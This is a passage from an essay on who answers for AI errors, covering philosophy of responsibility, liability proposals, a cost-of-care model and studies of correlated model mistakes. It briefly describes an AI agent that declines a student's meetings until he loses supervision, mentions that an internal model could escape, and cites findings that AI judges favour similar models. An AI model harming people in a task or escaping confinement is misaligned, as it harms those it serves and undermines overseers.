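Efstathiou also quotes Demosthenes on what an ambassador should answer for: the reports he made, the advice he gave, whether he followed his instructions, his timing, and whether he acted corruptly. All of these except corruption would suit a review of an AI agent. Corruption depends on motives, which a reviewer would have to look for in the people who built or deployed the agent. Software has no yearly term of office, so the closer model may be the interim check Aristotle describes, in which auditors from the city's Council inspected magistrates' accounts several times a year.

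### Four meanings of responsibility

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to separate several meanings of "responsibility". The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of his ship. He maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible. Some people thought he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and the courts held him responsible for his negligence and for the deaths.

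Hart found four senses of responsibility in the story. Role-responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as the captain's duty to keep people safe. Causal responsibility means only that something brought about a result, so a storm can have it. Liability-responsibility means that others may properly punish or blame someone, or make them pay compensation. Capacity-responsibility, which the doctors were judging, is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, to reason about it and to control one's conduct.

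A program that puts a decimal point in the wrong place is causally responsible for the wrong dose, much as a storm might be for a shipwreck. That doesn't make the program liable or show that it has the capacities Hart had in mind. Even if it lacks them, someone else may be liable, since employers often have to pay for harm they didn't personally cause. Many people arguing about whether "the AI is responsible" switch between these senses without noticing.

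### Duties that come with a role

In *Role Obligations* (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role and takes its content from the role's function. He thought people could have such obligations in roles they never chose, such as son or citizen, provided they would find the role acceptable on reflection. A dosing program has a function, so we can work out what it ought to do. But it probably cannot reflect on a role and accept it, so Hardimon's account explains the duties of the pharmacist who supervises the program better than any duty of the program itself.

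People can also use a role to avoid responsibility. *Ethics for Adversaries* (Arthur Applbaum, 1999) examines this partly through Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and later guillotined him for the revolutionaries. Sanson could say he was only doing his job under each government. Applbaum doubts that a role can make an act permissible just by renaming it. A lawyer who deceives a jury has deceived people, even if the profession calls it zealous advocacy. His argument also counts against the common disclaimer that health chatbots offer information, not medical advice. If the program asks for a child's weight and returns a dose in millilitres, a parent will use it as advice.

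### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Several decisions may contribute to an AI system's wrong dose recommendation. One team might license a medical reference with a misprint, another choose the test questions, a manager approve the health feature, and a hospital install it without checking children's doses. Each decision might look reasonable by itself. Writing about government in 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it.

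Thompson argued that individuals should answer for their own contributions, judged by what they caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. His approach holds persons responsible for a problem that arises from offices, and it needs good records of who did what. An organisation that doesn't keep these records can make the problem of many hands worse.

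A responsibility gap is worse than the many-hands case, where several people may each be partly at fault, because in a gap nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. Researchers now see this question arise with AI agents that act by themselves. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested some in a live laboratory setting and concluded in *Agents of Chaos* that responsibility for the resulting harms was unresolved.

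In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to close the gap by separating having to answer for an outcome from being to blame for it. In their example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that sorts her messages and declines unimportant meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Over time it declines so many of one student's requests that the student is left without supervision. The head of the group never saw the messages, and checking each one would have defeated the agent's purpose. Baum and colleagues argue that she still owes the student an explanation, because protecting students is part of her role and she could have taken precautions when she set the agent's instructions.

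Her explanation may clear her. She can justify what happened, for instance by showing that the declined meetings were less urgent than her other work. She can also offer an excuse, conceding that something went wrong but showing why blaming her would be unfair. Or she can show that the agent didn't cause the harm, or that preventing it was outside her role. She is open to blame only if such answers fail. Baum and colleagues call her position "strict moral answerability", by analogy with legal offences that don't require a guilty mind.

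Baum and colleagues discuss an objection to this from the philosopher David Shoemaker, that if nobody could have foreseen the harm, the person had no chance to respond to the reasons against it and so has nothing to answer for. They reply, following Kiener's earlier work, that she had an earlier chance, when she could have guarded against harms of that type. This reply is convincing if the type is something like "wrong doses for children", which any maker of a dosing program should think of. It is weaker if the harm is foreseeable only under a description as broad as "something going wrong". Baum and colleagues also developed their account for a single human overseer, and say it would need further work to cover institutions, which own most widely used systems.

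Even so, the distinction is useful for disclosure. A company that has to explain a wrong dose isn't thereby admitting negligence, just as an Athenian who submitted his accounts wasn't admitting theft. Aquinas's leniency towards slips by careful people can then apply when others judge the explanation, without excusing anyone from giving it.

### Only people can answer

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has long argued that people should answer for what software does. In 2017 she and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, opposed legal personality for AI systems, partly because companies might use an artificial "person" as a shield against liability. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, apply a similar view to government. They call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost an "ethics sink", and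 argue that such sinks result from design decisions and are not an inevitable result of using AI. For example, an agency that buys a welfare scoring system with no records of how it reached each result has chosen to make the system's errors hard to trace.

Schmitz and Bryson propose that public bodies keep clear and just lines of human accountability, make sure staff can verify that a system works, and use AI only where it doesn't damage their own legitimacy or ability to look after long-term public interests. They treat an AI system as part of the office, like its forms and procedures.

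Their argument depends on how penalties work. Officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions, and in return they bear little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. This bargain holds because officials care about their pay, promotion and liberty, so the state can discipline those who break it. A dosing program has none of these to lose, so the state cannot discipline it in the same way.

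This view fits a government office better than a company. In a democracy, elected officials are ultimately responsible, and voters can remove them. At a private developer, responsibility ends with executives and owners whom users can't vote out, so a regulator or a court has to hold them accountable. The view also requires the named person to have real control. If a clerk must approve 300 welfare scores a day, about one every minute and a half, the agency has someone to blame but the clerk won't catch many errors. Schmitz and Bryson's requirement that staff be able to verify the system is meant to prevent this, and it is probably the most expensive of the three to meet.

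### The job sets the standard

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an AI system should meet the norms appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should be able to agree on those norms. They reject simply training systems to satisfy the preferences of a user or the combined preferences of humanity.

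The system's role helps to settle what counts as an error. A tutor who holds back an answer so that a pupil can work it out is doing the job well, but a medical adviser who holds back the correct dose is not, unless there is a safety reason. The words on the screen might be identical, so nobody could classify the output as right or wrong without knowing the role.

The view that a system's role sets the standard doesn't settle who is accountable when the system falls short, and it is compatible with Bryson's view that a human must be. It gives only limited support to the stricter-standard view, because a role's authority would justify stricter treatment but capability alone would not. If the job of dosing adviser sets the standard, a hobbyist who offers doses must meet the same standard as OpenAI, which is close to the single-standard view.

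Most professional standards were developed for human professionals, which makes them difficult to apply to software. Suppose a doctor gives dosing advice to 25 patients a day and makes a tenfold mistake once in 100,000 answers, or about once in 18 years (4,000 working days). A profession might reasonably tolerate that rate. But if ChatGPT gave 40 million dosing answers a day, the same rate would produce 400 such mistakes daily. The standard may have been acceptable only because no doctor could see that many patients.

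Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, openly addresses this problem. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic tries to train into its Claude models. It compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, who use judgement rather than just following a checklist. As a test, it proposes that Claude consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then adjust for how Claude differs from a human.

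Two of the differences bear directly on leverage. Claude deals with a huge number of people in many different settings, which gives it kinds of influence that an individual professional lacks. Every copy of a given model generation also has the same weights, so the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Anthropic thus starts from a role-based standard and adds considerations specific to the AI filling the role. It doesn't work out how much more careful a system with a million times a doctor's reach should be, which would be hard to do in a document about character.

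The constitution addresses Claude but describes Anthropic as ultimately responsible for it, so the company's responsibility doesn't pass to the model. Anthropic also concedes that Claude's behaviour may not match the document, and promises to be open about the differences, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes on its models. In its announcement, Anthropic argued that publication lets people tell intended behaviours from unintended ones. This matters for errors because outsiders can't easily tell that an output was unintended without knowing what the developer wanted. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar calls the document a meaningful contribution to transparency and accountability, though he thinks the transparency could have meant more.

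### The system as defendant

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that it can be useful to hold an AI system itself accountable. They don't claim that it has a mind or deserves blame. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so a system might be sued without having the right to vote.

Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship. If the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, a court can seize the ship and sell it. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a rule that every system must have a responsible owner won't help, because there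 is no owner. A court could instead seize the agent's money or shut down its software.

They also borrow from Roman law, which let a slave owner give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, for doing business and limited the owner's liability to that fund. An AI agent might similarly need registered capital or insurance before it could trade. If it caused harm, authorities could take the money, cancel its registration or cut off its access to computing power.

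Leibo and colleagues recognise a weakness in the comparison with ships: a sanctioned agent, unlike a ship, might quickly copy itself and return under a new name. They suggest keeping permanent records of which systems descend from which, so that a copy stays linked to its parent's history. One version of their scheme, loosely inspired by Confucian role ethics, would identify agents by their roles and relationships. After a serious error, the agents that supervised the faulty one might also face sanctions, and later agents from the same line might face closer scrutiny.

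Whether sanctions would deter software is less clear. Schmitz and Bryson argue that law needs a guaranteed response to penalties, and they trace the human response partly to our capacity to suffer. Leibo and colleagues give sanctions several other purposes, such as removing or correcting a faulty agent, which don't require the agent to mind. If engineers retrain a model and it stops misplacing decimal points, parents are safer whether or not the model feels anything. To be deterred, an agent would have to change its conduct in advance to avoid a loss. A simple dosing program wouldn't do that, but an agent that plans ahead and manages money might, and one could test whether it does.

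A limited fund could also become the liability shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned about. If a company could put £10,000 into an agent's account and owe nothing more, it would have less reason to prevent a £1 million injury. The proposal is therefore most attractive for systems whose owners nobody can find. Leibo and colleagues assume that the companies supplying the underlying models are already accountable, and they don't propose personhood to excuse them. For ChatGPT, whose developer is easy to find, making the system a defendant would add little.

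The three views are therefore less opposed than they look. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are mainly concerned with what a system should do, which is close to Hart's role-responsibility. Bryson and Leibo are mainly concerned with liability, and they disagree most when a known company would like its system to be held liable instead. In that case, Bryson's view seems clearly better.

### Four cases

The table applies each view to four cases. Supporters of these views mostly don't discuss the cases, so the entries are inferences from their arguments.

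| Case | Only people can answer | The job sets the standard | The system can be held to account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model as tutor and medical adviser | Each deployer answers, and so does the developer for a shared defect. All of them disclose what they find. | Whoever gave the model the job answers by that job's standard, and discloses more about medical errors. | The agent in each job answers up to its funds. Its owner discloses errors to a registry. |
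| Retired model | The organisations that built and used it answer. Whoever now holds the records discloses. | The same organisations answer and disclose, by the standard of the job at the time. | Little is left to sanction. A registry passes the record on to successors. |
| Copy altered by another firm | The firm answers for its changes and the developer for inherited defects. Both disclose. | The firm answers for the copy's new job, and discloses to those who rely on it. | The altered copy answers, and the firm discloses its errors and its origin. |
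| Model used only inside its developer | The developer's managers answer, and report serious errors to an authority. | The developer answers by the standard of the internal job, and tells those who rely on the work. | The developer answers and discloses, because the owner is known. |

Suppose the same model misplaces a decimal point in a pupil's homework and in a child's dose of medicine. The pupil loses a mark, but the child could die, so it makes sense to require more precautions for dosing. Anthropic's usage policy similarly requires qualified human oversight for decisions that affect people's health, finances, legal rights, livelihoods or essential services, and disclosure to those affected that AI played a part, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026). That list doesn't include marking homework. Anthropic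 set November 12, 2026 as the date for the revised policy to take effect, but Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that the requirements for health and finance are older.

The standard of care for an AI model can depend on the role it fills, but its defects have to be disclosed to everyone who uses it, whatever the role. A person who taught arithmetic and practised medicine would take the same bad habit to both jobs, and a model used in a school and a hospital may likewise misplace decimal points in both. The school may notice first, because teachers check the answers. If it tells the developer and the developer doesn't tell the hospital, the hospital will keep using a program that its supplier knows to be faulty.

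Suppose a benefits agency stops using its welfare score, and a year later an auditor discovers that the score had counted some claimants' income twice. Horayot's rule for the king who has lost his throne seems right here. The agency should answer for the error by the standard that applied when it used the score, and retiring the score doesn't end its obligations. Later improvements in testing don't make an innocent error negligent.

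The duty to tell claimants begins when the agency learns of the error, as it did for the congregation in Leviticus. Some claimants may still be able to recover money or reopen a case, but only if they know about the error. By the time the agency discovers it, the manager who approved the score may have left. The new manager can reasonably be required to explain the error and arrange repayment without being blamed for it, while the old manager may deserve blame but no longer have access to the records. Role-based and person-based responsibility fall on different people here, and the claimants need both.

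All of this depends on whether the agency kept the software version, the inputs and the results. Athens barred its magistrates from leaving before their audit, and a comparable rule would bar an agency from deleting a system until a review period ends. For a health chatbot, such a rule would endanger privacy, because it would mean storing years of medical conversations. A developer could reduce the danger by keeping only the model and a sample of its answers, but it might then be unable to find the parents who received a wrong answer.

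A developer may let other firms download a model's weights and train it further. Suppose a medical software firm trains a copy on its own clinical notes, and the copy then gives ten times the correct dose. If the original model answers the same questions correctly, the extra training probably introduced the fault. If the original makes the same mistake, the developer has a defect to explain, though the firm should still have tested its copy before selling it to hospitals. Sometimes neither company alone is the cause, as when the extra training weakens the original's tendency to double-check doses.

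Baum and colleagues argue that one party's responsibility for a harm does not reduce another's, so the provider of a system and the person who directs it can each owe a full explanation. This approach would stop the two companies from blaming each other while the hospital learns nothing from either. It does not settle who should pay, or how much.

The firm should tell the hospitals and the developer about the fault, because other firms' copies may share it. But the developer may not know who downloaded the weights, so it can't warn those people privately, and a confidential report to an authority won't reach them either. For a defect in an openly available model, public disclosure may be the only way to reach everyone who needs to act on it.

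A model used only inside its developer may write software or run experiments, but the public doesn't ask it for advice, such as what dose of medicine to give a child. Baum and colleagues think that the right to demand an explanation belongs to those whose interests the person in charge was supposed to protect. For an internal model, this at first means the developer's own staff. The right extends to outsiders if the model's work is used outside the company, as when it writes code for a public product, or if the model itself could escape.

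A standard based on the job would be fairly modest for an internal coding assistant, which should follow its instructions and report honestly whether its tests passed. That standard could miss the main danger, which comes from the model's capability and the chance that confinement fails. Published standards may not help either. Anthropic, for example, wrote its constitution for its general-access models and notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Acton thought suspicion should grow where legal checks on the powerful were missing, and outsiders can check very little of what happens inside a laboratory.

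The public has a weak claim to hear about every bug in an experiment, and publishing the details of a security failure could help a thief. A confidential report to a regulator seems better for most serious internal errors. The developer could also file regular statements even when it has found nothing, as an Athenian official who had handled no money still had to declare that. Such a statement is little burden if it is true. If it later turns out to be false, the regulator can ask who signed it and what they knew.

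## The case for a stricter standard: how reach multiplies and aligns errors

At the same error rate, ChatGPT would give the wrong dose far more often than the hobbyist's program because far more people ask it. The modern case for a stricter standard starts from this multiplication of errors and, unlike many of the classical arguments, doesn't depend on anyone being guilty. A large number of errors isn't enough to make the case, though, because a widely used system also gives many good answers.

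### Volume

Suppose a small system answers 1 million questions a year and gets 2% wrong, while a large one answers 1 billion and gets 0.2% wrong. The small system makes 20,000 errors a year. The large one makes 2 million, 100 times as many, despite having one-tenth the error rate. To make only 20,000 errors, the large system would need an error rate of 0.002%, or one wrong answer in 50,000.

The large system is still the more reliable one. Each person who uses it runs a tenth of the risk, and if the same billion questions went to systems like the small one, they would produce 20 million errors. But higher volume makes an improvement more valuable. Removing a tenth of the errors prevents 2,000 a year in the small system and 200,000 in the large one. If the work costs the same for either system, improving the large one prevents 100 times as many errors for the same money.

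### How much care is worth its cost

Economists who study accident law have a standard way to turn this into a level of care. Let x be the amount a developer spends on care, n the number of uses, h the average harm from one error, in money, and p(x) the error rate that results from spending x. The aim is to make the combined cost of care and harm as small as possible:

x + n·h·p(x)

Suppose that p(x) = a·exp(−kx), where a is the error rate without any spending and k measures how quickly spending reduces it. Each extra pound then removes the same percentage of the remaining errors.

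Another pound is worth spending as long as it prevents more than a pound of harm. At spending level x, one more pound lowers the error rate by k·p(x), so it prevents k·n·h·p(x) pounds of harm. Spending should stop when that equals 1, which gives a best error rate of 1/(k·n·h). This rate is inversely proportional to reach, while achieving it costs ln(a·k·n·h)/k, which rises only with the logarithm of reach. The expected harm that remains, n·h·p(x), is 1/k however many people use the system.

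To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the error rate is 2% with no spending, each £1 million spent halves it, and an error does £100 of harm on average.

| | 1 million uses | 1 billion uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best error rate | 1.4% | 0.0014% |
| Spending on care | £0.47 million | £10.4 million |
| Errors that remain | about 14,400 | about 14,400 |
| Harm from those errors | £1.44 million | £1.44 million |

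The large system should have an error rate 1,000 times lower, which its developer can achieve by spending about 22 times as much. Both systems then make the same total number of errors. Requiring equal totals is right on these assumptions, although it looked absurdly strict for ChatGPT and the hobbyist's dosing program.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, including the shape of p(x). If doubling the spending only halves the error rate, the best rate falls with the square root of reach. A system with 1,000 times as many uses should then have an error rate about 32 times lower, at 32 times the spending, and it would still make 32 times as many errors. This standard is stricter, but much more mildly so. Some kinds of error may also have a minimum rate that more spending can't reduce.

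The calculation also treats care as a single expense that protects every user, like testing a model before release. Having a pharmacist check each dose is different, because twice as many doses need twice as many pharmacists. If all care cost a fixed amount per answer, n would multiply both the expense of care and the expected harm, so it would drop out, and the best error rate would be the same for a hobbyist as for OpenAI. Reach is therefore a good reason to demand more testing and outside review, but a poor reason to demand more checking of individual answers. Human checks have to be justified by h, which is larger when an output has authority or its effects are hard to undo. Capability isn't a separate term in the calculation, and matters only by affecting what people let a system do.

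The calculation's other simplifications are less serious. It assumes that harms simply add up, that the number of uses stays fixed, and that both developers pay the same for an improvement. It also ignores good answers that care might suppress, for instance if a cautious system refuses to discuss medicine. Finally, it describes what is best for everyone together, but a developer that pays for the care and not for the harm has little reason to spend even the £0.47 million, so someone has to impose the standard.

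In the example, the best amount to spend is zero below about 720,000 uses a year, which would excuse a hobbyist whose system answers 50 questions a day. That may trouble people who favour the stricter standard. Part of the answer is that £100 is far too low for a wrong dose. At £10,000 per error, the threshold drops to about 7,200 uses a year, and the hobbyist's system has 18,250. A minimum standard could also apply to everyone, with extra demands that rise with reach. Defenders of a single standard can reply that all this is one rule with different inputs.

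### Errors that arrive together

So far the argument has used averages. How far the actual number of errors strays from the average depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning that one wrong answer makes others more likely. If each of N answers has a chance p of being wrong, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of wrong answers is

N·p(1−p)·[1 + (N−1)·r]

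The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average. A system that gives a million answers a day with an error rate of 1% makes 10,000 errors on an average day. If the errors are independent, r is zero and the standard deviation is about 100, so nearly every day will have between 9,700 and 10,300 errors. If r is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 9,950, almost as large as the average.

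Systems with the same seemingly negligible correlation of 0.01 can behave very differently. One might make no errors on half of all days and 20,000 on each of the others. Another might make about 9,900 on an ordinary day but get all million answers wrong roughly once in 27 years. Someone who audited the second system for a year would probably see nothing unusual.

The average is the same in all these cases, so correlation affects the expected total harm only when harms don't simply add up, which is often the case. A city's hospitals can treat ten poisoned children in a day but not a thousand. People also protect themselves by asking for a second opinion, which helps only if the second adviser doesn't tend to make the same mistake.

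Another copy of the same model gives a poor second opinion because the copies share their weights, as Anthropic's constitution acknowledges for Claude. A parent could ask another company's model instead. Whether that helps depends on how often models from different developers fail on the same questions.

### Shared mistakes across developers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On Helm, run by Stanford, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, and pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options.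 Pairs there chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. Switching suppliers therefore seems to provide less independence as models improve.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, takes the agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show and divides it by the largest excess possible. It also uses the probability each model gives to every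 option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The tests were all multiple choice, and Goel and colleagues point out that most people use these models for free text.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are hard for everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of excess agreement "can virtually disappear" depending on the analyst's choices, such as how to allow for difficulty. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote Kim's paper, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group. The objection is a good one if the question is whether AI companies have made their products too alike. It matters less to a parent who gets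 the same wrong medicine dose from two chatbots, because the second opinion has failed whether the cause was similar training or a hard question. The cause does affect the remedy, since more variety among developers won't help with a question that is hard for every model.

Kim's and Goel's results come from models that are old by the standards of late 2026. The best evidence on newer ones is in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), which tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. The models agreed more than expected by chance, even after allowing for tempting wrong answers. The paper also estimated how much structure two models' writing shares by measuring how much space a compression program saves when it stores their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement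 was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Variety therefore seems to reduce shared mistakes, although even quite different models had some in common. But the chance baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so part of the excess may come from questions that are hard for every model.

Forecasting is a useful test because many people's errors tend to cancel out when they are unrelated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. But 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are,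 because part of the correlation is automatic. Two forecasters who always say 50% have identical errors, whatever their reasons.

Spiro also found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd did move towards the models' answers. But once Spiro allowed for the crowd's general movement towards the truth, the models had no statistically significant influence (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so this is weak evidence either way. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than all three models, so they had little reason to copy the models, whereas a parent with a sick child at midnight may have more reason to rely on one.

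In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on quiz answers in a simulated market. The correlation between the copies' errors, ρ, was 0.70. N forecasters with this correlation are worth N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent ones, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ. Markets with 40 copies did no better than markets with five, within the margin of error.

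Across different families of models, the correlation fell to 0.40, so ten forecasters were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers teach a model to favour the answers raters like. In one family, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. These were small, older models, and the quiz questions covered common misconceptions, which may mislead every model in the same way. Still, a method for making models more helpful may also make their mistakes more uniform.

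Together, these studies are good evidence that a second chatbot is a weaker safeguard than it looks. They give much less reason to trust precise figures about the systems people use now.

### Whether anyone catches the error

An error does less harm if the user notices it, and people do adjust to mistakes they can see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents for success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool's success rate had carried over exactly, its expected payout would have dropped from 45 to 25 cents, so bids fell with more errors, but by much less than the expected payout. Anthis and colleagues had expected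 mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

People can learn this way only from errors they see. A parent whose chatbot gives one wrong dose in 100,000 answers will almost certainly never see one, and will reasonably come to trust it. Users who do get a wrong dose will therefore often have stopped checking the answers.

Even when people check, they often miss what is wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people a picture, a short scenario and an AI system's reasoning about whether the conduct in it was acceptable. Some of the reasoning had a planted flaw. People flagged 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of cases where the reasoning left out an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of their correct flags were presumably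 lucky guesses. A confident tone made them less likely to notice a flaw, although it had no clear effect on how much they said they trusted the system. Moral judgements are harder to check than doses, but an omission can be deadly in medicine, for instance if an answer doesn't account for what else the child has taken.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested over 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. The model was right on 69% of items, and the majority answer of several people was right on 50%. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items, which leaves human checkers little to add. On the items where the model was least sure, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People improved mostly by accepting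 correct suggestions, and seldom by rejecting wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong.

These participants came from an online panel. A pharmacist would do better on doses, but most people who ask a chatbot about medicine aren't pharmacists.

Detection may also get worse as models become more capable, though this is less certain. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well a reader can use a model's explanation to tell whether its answer is right. They gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so that a reader who accepted everything wouldn't score well just because the model was usually right. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the least checkable answers, and the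 difference was mainly in their wrong answers. Preference training seemed to contribute. In a test of one small model, raters read explanations for wrong arithmetic answers they had accepted before seeing an explanation. They caught 72% of these errors when the explanations came from a version without preference training, but only 60% when they came from a version with it.

Nearly all the raters were AI models. The human check involved 19 students and 40 maths problems, and the students did slightly worse with explanations (81%) than without (84%). So it is plausible that better models make mistakes that are harder to detect, but there is little evidence from people.

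If users catch a smaller share of a better system's errors, that weakens the common reply that better systems need less scrutiny. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as the old one, but users catch 20% of them instead of 60%. The same number of errors then goes uncaught. In the precaution formula, worse detection raises h, the average harm per error, and so lowers the best error rate.

Developers can use one model to check another, but correlated errors make these checks less reliable too. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as 67% correct, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. A developer that relies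 on an AI checker therefore needs some evidence that the checker fails on different questions from the model it checks.

### The same person shut out everywhere

Correlated errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same 20 employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 5% of them. There will be about 1,000 wrongful rejections, an average of one per person. If the employers err independently, practically nobody is rejected by all 20. If they all use the same screening program on the same information, the error rate and the total stay the same, but 50 people are rejected by all 20 employers and the other 950 are wrongly rejected by none.

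The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman built an argument on this in 2022. They first concede that a single arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but this mainly harms the employer's own interests, and employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue those interests efficiently. An arbitrary decision can still wrong an applicant if, for example, it discriminates by race or breaks a promise about how the selection would work. Otherwise, the applicant can try another firm with different quirks.

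When one program replaces thousands of recruiters, the firms that use it share the same quirks. Creel and Hellman argue that being shut out of a large part of working life, or of borrowing, is a serious moral matter on almost any theory of what people need. They object to the exclusion because it is systematic. An accurate rule can also exclude people everywhere, but its accuracy provides some justification that an arbitrary rule lacks entirely. The seriousness depends on how much of the market uses the rule and how important the opportunity is. Because the argument is about reach, it applies even if the widely used program is no less accurate than the recruiters it replaced.

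Their remedies include breaking up dominant suppliers and adding some randomness to decisions. They doubt that more suppliers would be enough, because models trained on the same data tend to learn the same quirks. Kim and colleagues' results support that doubt. They simulated a market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random, ranked real CVs with it and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked its interviewees independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably bad candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down.

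Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, found less cause for concern when they tested 50 open and commercial language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but people were rarely rejected by all of them. Changing the prompt also produced some variety within a single model. Two employers who use the same model but write their own prompts may therefore give an applicant more than one chance.

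Deployed systems offer a more direct test. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Creel (2026), obtained records of about 4 million applications by 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. The data cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and 10% of the candidates who applied at least four times were rejected every time, significantly more than the researchers' baseline, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. This is good evidence that the pattern exists outside simulations, but it doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, since a person can be a weak candidate for every job they applied for.

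There are also economic arguments for a shared algorithm. Employers still have to fill their posts, so when some applicants are rejected everywhere, others get more offers. Using a theoretical model, Peng and Garg showed in 2024 that when employers share an algorithm, they select worse candidates, but more applicants get their first choice of job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can be more accurate than many separate ones if it pools several algorithms. In its simulations, a pooled system chose the best candidates, separate systems came a close second and a single ordinary algorithm came third.

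These arguments weaken the claim that sharing makes everyone worse off, but the 50 people in the example still lose, and someone else's choice of jobs doesn't compensate them. A developer whose program screens a whole sector should therefore have to look for people it repeatedly misjudges, since an average error rate won't reveal them. An employer with one vacancy can't do this and doesn't need to.

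### Finding and repairing a shared error

The best objection to the argument from correlation is that a shared error is also easier to find and fix. When thousands of doctors each have their own bad habits, someone has to correct each doctor separately. A developer can correct a model once, and every user of its service has the new version the next day.

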